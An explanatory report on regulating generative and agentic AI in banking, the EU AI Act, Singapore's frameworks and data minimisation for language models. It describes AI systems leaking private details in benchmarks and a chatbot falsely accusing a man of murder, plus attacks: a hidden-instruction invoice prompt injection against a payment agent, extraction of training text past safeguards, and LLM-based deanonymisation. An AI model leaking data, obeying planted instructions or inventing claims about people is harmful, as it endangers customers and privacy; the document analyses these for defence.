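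A second opinion article in the same newspaper, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the agencies. It calls full validation before deployment nearly impossible for these tools, because vendors keep updating the models and staff keep finding new uses for them. This seems too strong for a tool with one task. A bank that uses a language model only to summarise complaints can test it on 1,000 old complaints before launch. But the bank has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, and it may not learn of every change.

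Officials outside the three agencies also disagreed about how much was missing from existing rules. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have usable tools even without new rules. In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. By then, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, which Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

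In April, the three federal agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July the consultancy CRA still described this request for information as planned, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it does not appear to have come out since. Meanwhile, three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, according to unnamed sources cited by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. Their questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

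### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, or "super intelligence" in the new federal terminology. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the OCC says the April guidance covers other kinds of AI. The OCC tells examiners not to treat these systems as a separate risk category, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite (how much risk they will accept) for them. Yet the framework has sixteen components of its own, under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

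The two positions are compatible because risk categories and components are different things. A category is a kind of trouble a bank could be in, such as credit losses, breaches of the law or operational failures. The components are mostly areas of control that a bank already has, including privacy, cybersecurity, vendor management and internal audit, and the OCC describes how AI could affect each one. A chatbot that sends money to the wrong person causes an operational loss, just as a clerk who made the same mistake would. But with a chatbot, the bank also has to consider that a vendor can replace the underlying model.

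The OCC thus largely agrees with EPIC on harms but is more cautious on techniques. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that some principles of model risk management may be "instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to change how often and how broadly they validate a system, and who validates it, because its answers can vary between runs and its vendor may update it continuously.

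The OCC also suggests that banks grade a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency they have transferred to it and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes deterministic rule-based software from its definition of a model.

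To see how the framework might work, suppose a bank's customer-service agent answers questions in a chat window, transfers money between a customer's own accounts and pays other people on request. It receives 40,000 payment requests a day, of which 2,000 are for recipients the customer has never paid.

The bank first defines the agent's purpose by writing down what it may and may not do, which systems it can reach and when a person must step in. The agent might be allowed to make payments of up to $500 but not to change a customer's address or raise an overdraft limit. If it could raise overdraft limits, its mistakes would create credit risk as well as operational risk.

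To assess risk, the bank considers how serious each action is and whether staff could reverse it. Staff can easily undo a transfer between a customer's own savings and current accounts, but a payment to a stranger may be gone within seconds. Because one model performs actions with very different risks, the bank has reason to grade them separately.

Those grades determine the level of human control. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. If each approval takes two minutes, approving the 2,000 daily payments to new recipients would take about 67 hours of work a day, or nine people working seven-and-a-half-hour shifts. Approving all 40,000 payments would take about 178 people, which would defeat most of the purpose of having the agent. The bank would more likely approve payments to new recipients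 and only monitor the rest.

It would also limit the damage from an attack. The OCC's cybersecurity component treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. For example, a customer might upload an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden instructions to pay another account. A $500 limit in the payment software still works if the model follows the hidden instructions, but a limit written in the model's own instructions may not.

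For oversight, the bank names an executive who is responsible for the agent and chooses what to measure. Even if the agent handles 99.9% of requests correctly, it gets 40 wrong every day, and one of those could empty a customer's account. Morrison Foerster therefore lists rare but harmful events as something to monitor alongside average performance.

Resilience means being able to switch off the payment function while customers continue to pay through the ordinary app or by phone. The bank should rehearse this and prepare for customers who use outside agents to deal with it. Assurance is the evidence that the controls still work. For example, the bank might plant false invoices in a test account every week and repeat all its tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

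Almost every step in this example has a precedent in how banks control their staff, with spending limits, second signatures and audits. The example lacks the outcomes analysis done on credit models, which compares their predictions with results. The bank compensates by restricting what the agent can do, which protects the bank even when nobody knows how often the model will be wrong.

The framework is not binding, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Even so, a bank that knows its examiner's sixteen headings will probably prepare an answer under each. Orrick notes that, according to industry feedback and the OCC's own comments, the 2011 guidance was more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended. The American Banker article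 on unanswered questions adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the 2011 document was legally a rule, although it was labelled guidance.

### The EU's extra chapter

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft classified AI by use, and the final law keeps that scheme. The law bans some uses, places heavy duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency for others and leaves the rest alone. Irigoyen and colleagues list chatbots and deepfakes in the limited-risk tier, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI.

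This scheme does not cover a general-purpose model until someone builds a product on it. A small company that turned a language model into a tool for ranking job applicants would then have to meet all the high-risk duties, including documenting a model it could not inspect, while the developer, which had the information, would have no duties. This gap was hard to ignore after ChatGPT's release, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect their own developers. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter with two levels of duty.

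| Category | Example | Main requirements | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Social scoring | Ban | February 2025 |
| High-risk use that the Act lists | Hiring, credit scoring | Risk management, data governance, records, human oversight, accuracy and security | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product | Some medical devices | The same | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
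| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure to users, marking of AI content | August 2026, with some extra time for marking by existing systems |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Little or nothing | Not applicable |
| General-purpose model | A large language model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | August 2025 |
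| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The largest language models | All of the above, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | August 2025 |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the systemic risks the model could create, and must include adversarial testing in its evaluations.

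Unlike the rest of the Act, the threshold depends on how the developer made the model, not on what anyone does with it. It is easy to apply but only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a more capable model and stay below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

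In November 2025, by contrast, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The proposal was part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The Commission first wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with final deadlines that would apply even if they were not. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and the amendments delayed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

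The delay has widened the gap between two sets of duties in the Act. Those for general-purpose models were always due to apply a year before those for the listed high-risk uses, and the gap is now 28 months. The high-risk rules are the part of the Act that most resembles a general AI risk framework. Until December 2027, a company that uses a language model to rank job applicants does not have to follow them, although the model's developer can be fined for poor documentation. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to the company.

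### Singapore's wider instruments

Singapore has no general AI statute. It published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* in 2019, which advises companies to identify the features of an AI system that most affect people and choose controls in proportion to those effects. In May 2024, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its AI Verify Foundation published a companion framework for generative AI. It keeps older themes such as accountability, data and security, and gives more space to incident reporting and to showing where content came from. Another companion framework, for AI agents, followed in January 2026.

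Singapore extended the process checks in AI Verify, its AI testing framework, to generative AI, but it needed a new tool for technical tests. AI Verify launched in 2022 with process checks based on eleven principles, including transparency, fairness and human oversight, and software for technical tests. That software could test models that classify or predict from tables and images, but not large language models. In 2024 the authorities released Project Moonshot, which runs sets of test questions on a language model and helps people red-team it. A later starter kit for applications built on language models covers risks such as confabulation, unwanted content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

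The existing principles still apply to generative AI, but the tests designed for earlier systems do not. This is roughly what we would expect if EPIC is right about the kinds of harm but too confident about the techniques for managing them. For example, a fairness test for a credit model compares error rates across groups of applicants, so it needs a correct answer for each applicant. The same test can't be used on a request for a poem, because there is no correct answer to measure errors against.

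The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, took almost the opposite approach to the American agencies' April guidance. Its draft guidelines on AI risk, released for consultation in November 2025, cover all financial institutions and expressly include generative AI and agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and judge the materiality of each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Controls would run from the choice of data to monitoring and changes after launch. Nearly all of these measures would be familiar to American model-risk managers. Institutions would have twelve months to adapt once the guidelines were final.

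### One agent, three sets of rules

None of the three jurisdictions exempted generative AI, but all of them changed their existing instruments. China instead introduced new measures specifically for generative AI services in 2023. Irigoyen and colleagues explain that these measures require a security evaluation for any service that could sway public opinion.

The three differ in how they treat the money-moving agent. Under the EU's AI Act it is probably a limited-risk system, because payments are not on the list of high-risk uses, and the bank's main duty is to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If the agent also judged whether a customer could borrow, it would become high-risk. An OCC examiner would see the power to move money as itself a reason for stronger controls. The Singaporean draft would lead to a similar result, since a bank would have to consider the agent's impact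 and its own reliance on it. European payment and security rules fill some of the gap, but a fixed list of uses is poorly suited to a system whose risk depends on which tools its deployer has connected to it.

The three also place the burden on different parties. American and Singaporean financial regulators make the bank responsible for managing a model it did not build. The Federal Reserve expects banks to understand and monitor the vendor models its guidance covers, even though it acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods. The EU gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a legal right to information from the model's developer, whereas an American bank has to negotiate for the same information in its contract.

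## How much can data minimisation limit the harms of generative AI?

Data minimisation rests on the idea that nobody can leak, steal or misuse personal data that a company never collected or has already deleted. British law kept the GDPR's duty to minimise after Brexit. EPIC told NIST that minimisation was the strongest way to limit harmful uses of sensitive information in AI systems. But lawmakers wrote the duty with databases in mind. Training a language model takes far more text than most databases hold, and nobody can look up or delete a single record inside the model.

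### The legal test for a credit model

Under the GDPR, a lender that wants to use personal data must state its purpose, show that the data is necessary for that purpose, weigh the intrusion against the benefit, and delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose.

Suppose the lender decides on 50,000 loan applications a year with a model that uses twelve facts about each applicant and misjudges 5% of applications. A vendor offers software that also reads the contact list on the applicant's phone, and in a trial it lowers the error rate to 4.9%. The lender would make 50 fewer mistakes a year, but it would also copy 50,000 contact lists. If each list holds 200 names, that is 10 million entries, mostly about people who never asked it for a loan. The lists are useful but hardly necessary, and the intrusion is out of proportion to the benefit. Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to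 the EU's highest court, made a similar distinction in a case about Meta, writing that it is not enough for processing "merely to be of use to the controller", meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

The lender can also limit data retention by deleting borrowers' files once it no longer needs them. It can still keep the model, which in a simple case has a dozen or so weights that reveal almost nothing about any one borrower.

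### Web-scale training

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot test its data column by column. It can retrain a credit model without the contact lists in minutes and compare the results, but training a large language model takes weeks or months. The results would not settle the matter anyway, because more data nearly always helps. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to their errors in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

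loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Each doubling of D shrinks the last term by about 18%, and the term never reaches zero. No point on this curve separates necessary data from data that is merely useful. One person's data makes no measurable difference to the loss, so a developer could leave out any individual's data without harming the model. This suggests that nobody's data is necessary, but leaving out everyone's would remove much of the web from the training data.

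EPIC describes current development as "data maximalist" because developers have an incentive to collect ever more data, whatever its quality or relevance. It warns that a model may then disclose accurate but sensitive information in an unrelated conversation or under attack. In its February filing, EPIC wanted the company to have to prove that its processing is necessary and proportionate. It acknowledged that this rule would disrupt the business model behind much scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The argument is strongest for data that a developer plainly doesn't need, such as faces or medical records in a model meant to write software, and weaker for ordinary web text, where EPIC doesn't explain how to calculate how much is necessary.

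The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that developers may sometimes train models on personal data without consent. The usual legal basis is "legitimate interest", which requires that the interest be lawful and clearly stated, that the processing be necessary for it, and that people's rights not outweigh it. Building a chatbot to assist users can count as such an interest. The developer should describe the type of model, its expected functions and what is already known about its deployment. The developer must also consider whether less personal data, or none, would serve the purpose.

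Much depends on how well a less intrusive alternative has to work. The EDPB looks for options that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but in a footnote it quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who wrote in 2008 that an alternative need only perform adequately. If the alternative must be equally effective, the developer will nearly always be able to justify using the larger dataset, because a model trained on less data will usually be slightly worse. A regulator applying the adequacy standard could insist on a smaller, filtered dataset whenever the resulting chatbot still works adequately.

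National regulators have mostly avoided setting a limit on the amount of training data. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said in its 2025 recommendations that minimisation allows large training datasets if developers select and clean the data to avoid processing personal data needlessly. It says developers who scrape data should define their criteria in advance, delete irrelevant data and exclude certain sources, such as sites that object to scraping. The CNIL also allows developers who cannot list every future use to describe the type of system and its main functions instead. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interest was the only likely legal basis for training on scraped data under current practices. It expects developers to explain why they could not obtain the data another way, such as by licensing it from publishers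 who had told people about the use.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in Germany refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Applying the standard that favours developers, the court found in a preliminary ruling that Meta had no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective.

### Draft guidance and a proposed amendment

Regulators' newest guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), asks for more detail about what developers do before, during and after training. The guidelines, a draft for public consultation, note that scraping often happens without people's knowledge. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, developers are much more likely to pass the balancing test if they filter their data, replace identifying details with codes, publish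 lists of the sites they scrape, offer opt-outs and take measures against memorisation. Accidentally scraping some sensitive data is not automatically unlawful if the developer has such safeguards. EPIC urged the EDPB to go further.

*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a critique on the legal blog Privacy World, credits the draft with stating that a developer may not know what it has collected and that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned, but objects that the draft does not always adjust its requirements to these limits. The objection seems fair. Even if a developer can find a person's web page in its training data, deleting the page does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

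EU lawmakers are considering whether to write AI training into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed recognising AI development and operation as a potential legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that companies would still have to show necessity, pass the balancing test, minimise data and give people an unconditional right to object. In February 2026, European data protection authorities called the clause unnecessary because existing law already allowed such processing in some cases, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. By April, the member states opposed it too, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported.

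The member states reversed this position in October. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that they had agreed on a text containing a version of the clause, now numbered Article 88bis. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the balancing test remains because it is part of legitimate interest. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, instead reads the text as a presumption that AI companies' interests prevail, and calls this "digital expropriation". It also points out that the Council's text refers only to the existing right to object, which applies in specific cases, so the governments appear to have dropped the Commission's unconditional right. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had recommended the clause in June, along with an exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally in training.

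The Council's version of that exception fits the technology better than a simple duty to delete. According to Cornelißen, developers could not deliberately collect health data or other sensitive categories of data, and would have to remove any they found. If removal was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. None of this is law yet. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027.

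A legal basis permits developers to process personal data, but they also have a separate duty to minimise it. Even if the amendment passes, they will still have to show that they limited personal data where they could. In practice, regulators are focusing less on dataset size and more on whether a model can reveal personal data from its training set.

### How models memorise

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next in a passage more probable. If the model sees the same passage many times, every token in it becomes easier to predict. The probability of producing the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a modest gain on each token can increase it greatly. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it will produce the whole passage in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per token,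 it will do so in about 60% of attempts.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation in a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it continued with exactly the right 50 tokens. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel instead let models write freely and counted how often the output reproduced a training passage.

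| Change | Effect on memorisation | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of a passage in the training data instead of 1 | The model writes it about 1,000 times as often | Kandpal and colleagues |
| 10 times as many parameters | The share of test passages completed exactly rises by 19 percentage points | Carlini and colleagues |
| A prompt of 450 tokens instead of 50 | The share completed exactly rises from 33% to 65% in the largest model | Carlini and colleagues |

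Larger models have more room to store rare details. A longer prompt helps because it matches fewer passages. For example, many letters begin "Thank you for your order", but few continue with the same name, date and order number. The percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately included a lot of repeated text. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set.

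A large language model does not keep exact copies of most of its training text, so a person's risk depends heavily on how often, and in what form, their details appear in that text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, whereas 15 trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 60,000 gigabytes.

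When minimising data, which data a developer removes matters more than how much. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted invented personal details and other test passages into training sets of different sizes. A password that appeared once in a small dataset was easier to recover than one that appeared once in a large dataset, so they recommend diluting sensitive text with more training data. A developer who halves the dataset but leaves the sensitive passages in it may therefore increase the risk to the people those passages describe.

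### Removing duplicates

Deduplication means deleting repeated text before training. The web contains a lot of repeated text because sites copy news reports, legal notices and product descriptions from one another. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee and colleagues (2022) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original dataset and on deduplicated versions, then had each model generate text without a prompt.

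About 1.9% of the tokens the original model generated were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After the researchers removed exact repeats from that data, the share fell to about 0.14%. The models trained on deduplicated data also predicted new text as well or better, and needed fewer training steps. Unlike most privacy measures, deduplication therefore has almost no downside for the developer.

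Suppose ten websites carry the same page with somebody's home address, and a model reproduces it once in every 100,000 replies. Kandpal and colleagues' result implies that removing nine of the copies from the training data would cut the rate by a factor of 1,000, to once in 100 million. A service that writes a billion replies a day would then disclose the address ten times a day instead of 10,000, so the person would still not be safe.

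Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and both removed identical or nearly identical text, but the same address can also appear in ten different sentences. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, Shilov and colleagues found that an altered copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A filter that looks for long identical strings misses such altered copies.

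Newer work on extraction, the recovery of training text from a finished model, shows that models still memorise some of their training text. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues found that one large open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, though it had not memorised most of the books they tested. In January 2026 Ahmed and colleagues reported recovering long, nearly exact passages of books from commercial models by four developers, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The amount they recovered varied greatly between models. Famous books are an extreme case because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. These results show that safeguards on a chatbot's output can fail, but not that a stranger could recover an address that appeared once in the training data.

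Courts have begun to consider whether a model that has memorised a text legally contains a copy of it. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, and that these copies infringed copyright. A week earlier, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the images it had learned from. The same question arises for personal data, which the EDPB says may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of getting anyone's data out is insignificant.

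That standard gives developers a strong reason to prevent memorisation, since the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model. It is also hard to meet, because the EDPB wants regulators to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, and notes that a successful test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested.

### Filtering and differential privacy

Filters search the training data for personal details and delete or replace them. They can recognise email addresses and card numbers fairly reliably because these follow a pattern. They have more trouble with a sentence such as "the baker's eldest daughter is back in hospital", which identifies someone in a small town without naming them. Even a small error rate matters in a large dataset, because a filter that catches 99% of 10 million phone numbers leaves 100,000 in the data.

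Removing one person's details from training data can even expose another's. Borkar and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, found that after they removed some people's details and retrained, models could memorise other people's details that the original models had not. Filtering also removes useful information. Deleting every name would protect private people, but the model could no longer identify who wrote a novel or signed a treaty.

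Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a search for particular details. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set of results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The record might be one passage of text. The parameter ε limits how much that passage can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If a model trained without the passage would have a 1% chance of revealing some fact, then with ε = 2, including the passage can multiply that chance by at most about e^2, or 7.4, raising it to about 7.4%. Developers enforce this limit by capping each passage's influence on every training step and then adding random noise.

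Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters that it released in September 2025. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages. But VaultGemma answered about 11% of the questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with about 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. It did worse because a method that stops a model from depending on any one passage also stops it from learning facts that few passages mention. Google judged VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

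The guarantee also weakens when information is repeated in the training data. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens. If a fact appears in ten such passages, the factor can grow to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. A developer who wants real protection from differential privacy still has to remove duplicates first.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

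Developers can also leave text out of training data because of the information it contains. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. They flagged suspicious documents using a list of terms, then checked many of these with a trained classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required.

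The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, as someone who had downloaded an open model might. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did.

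This filtering extends minimisation beyond personal data, to a risk with no close counterpart in credit scoring. But the experiment covered one field and fairly small models, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. An agent with a search engine can find such information for itself.

Filtering probably works best on specialised knowledge concentrated in a few documents. It is less clearly the right approach for offensive language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) found that including some toxic text in training made it easier to steer a small model away from such language afterwards, possibly because a model that has learned to recognise insults is easier to teach not to use them.

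### Prompts, stored chats and mailboxes

Data minimisation suits the use of a model better than its training, because each request has a specific purpose. If someone wants a politer version of an email to their landlord, the model needs the email's wording but not the landlord's name, the address of the flat or the rent.

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) measured how much sensitive detail people could leave out of their prompts. They tried deleting each detail or replacing it with something vaguer, such as "a city" for "Leeds", and checked whether the answer was still as good. About 86% of the details could be removed for GPT-5, but only 19% for a very small model, so more capable models can apparently manage with less context. However, the models were poor at predicting which details were unnecessary and tended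 to keep too much. A tool that minimises prompts automatically would therefore need its own testing.

Companies also store a great deal of what people reveal in chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking its consumer users whether it could train on their chats, and extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. A model trained on chats can memorise parts of these private conversations.

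Stored chats carry a risk even if nobody trains a model on them. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September, and the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A short retention period would have protected users from most other demands for their chats, but not from an order to stop deleting them. A provider can avoid this problem only by processing conversations without storing them or by processing them on the user's own device.

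Giving an AI agent access to a mailbox increases the potential for harm. Suppose a user with 20,000 emails asks an agent when their train leaves. If the agent can read the whole mailbox, its search may bring up medical letters and messages from a lawyer. Instead, the user's mail software could find the booking and pass only that email to the agent. The agent would then have nothing else from the mailbox to disclose, even if it misbehaved or an attacker tricked it. This strict form of minimisation does not depend on the model's judgement.

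When researchers do rely on the model's judgement, the results are mixed:

- Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, had models carry out tasks such as writing a message after reading private material. GPT-4 disclosed sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy.
- Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, tested whether web agents used private information only where the task required it. Agents built on models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all sometimes entered details they didn't need. Better instructions reduced the problem.
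- Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave models a stored profile of a user and a series of tasks. GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the user's details after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1%.

The newest of these models is more than a year old, and later ones may leak less. The pattern in *CIMemories* matters more than any single figure because small leaks add up over months of use. GPT-5 would look almost perfect in a test that examined one task at a time.

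Regulators are still working on this. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees many American technology companies in the EU, devoted a chapter to data minimisation in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its supervision of AI since 2021. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, the Commission said it had been in contact with several global companies about agents and the training of related models.

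### Facts that nobody supplied

A language model can work out private facts from harmless ones. Staab and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Beyond Memorization*, one of the papers on inference that the EDPB cites. They gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at a small fraction of the cost of human investigators. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, which is known for this traffic rule.

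Minimising the training data would not prevent this, because the model needs information about traffic rules in Melbourne, which is not personal data, and the user supplies the comment. Removing names from the comment does not help either. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous accounts with real identities. In their best results, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches.

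This could undermine one of the EU's proposed reforms. Cornelißen reports that, under the Council's text, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. As models make identification easier, fewer recipients will meet that condition.

The American standards agency, NIST, now lists inference as a privacy risk in its own right in version 1.1 of its voluntary Privacy Framework, released on 8 December (NIST, 2026). According to *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026), NIST warns that models can infer sensitive details about people and suggests that teams decide how much personal data a model needs. The agency's 2025 draft, quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, already described models that estimate personal attributes.

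A defender of minimisation can reply that the principle covers use as well as collection. Under the GDPR, an inference about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is wrong, so an employer that asks a chatbot to guess whether an applicant is pregnant needs a justification for making that inference. This reply works for companies that follow the law, but the principle does little to stop a stalker who has a copy of an open model.

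### Confabulation from clean data

EPIC also recommended minimisation and data audits to address confabulation, which it traced to training data. Research on the causes of confabulation only partly supports this. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can be expected to produce errors even if its training data contains none. Their result applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to behave as assistants.

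Birthdays illustrate the argument because no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so a model can only learn birthdays one by one. Suppose the training data contains the correct birthdays of 10,000 people, and 2,000 of these appear exactly once. A classic statistical result is that the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. A base model that has learned what biographies look like will still produce birthdays for people whose dates it never properly learned. The theory predicts that it will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

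Minimisation could make false claims about people more of a problem, because removing reliable text about someone leaves the model with more to guess. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's privacy regulator that ChatGPT had described him as a convicted child murderer. The false story included his real home town and the correct number of his children. Deleting these true details from the training data might have made the story less convincing, but would not have stopped the model from inventing a crime.

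Better data still helps with errors that a model copies, and the proof doesn't rule out other remedies. A developer can train a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. The GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data accurate addresses false statements about people more directly than minimisation does.

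### When fairness needs sensitive data

A lender that has deleted every record of its applicants' ethnicity cannot directly check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. EPIC anticipates this objection to data minimisation and counts fairness audits among the legitimate uses of data. The EDPB agrees, but only if the company names bias testing as a purpose and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice.

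A lender can calculate how much data is necessary for this purpose. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants in one group and 14% in another. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so the test would probably miss the problem. With 2,000 in each, the margin is about two points, and the gap is clear. The lender could therefore ask 4,000 volunteers for their ethnicity rather than record it for all 50,000 applicants, store the answers apart from its loan files and delete them after the test.

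The EU's AI Act already permits some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The Commission proposed extending this permission to other systems, according to Digital Watch. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion On Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026) reports that the data protection authorities asked for strict limits.

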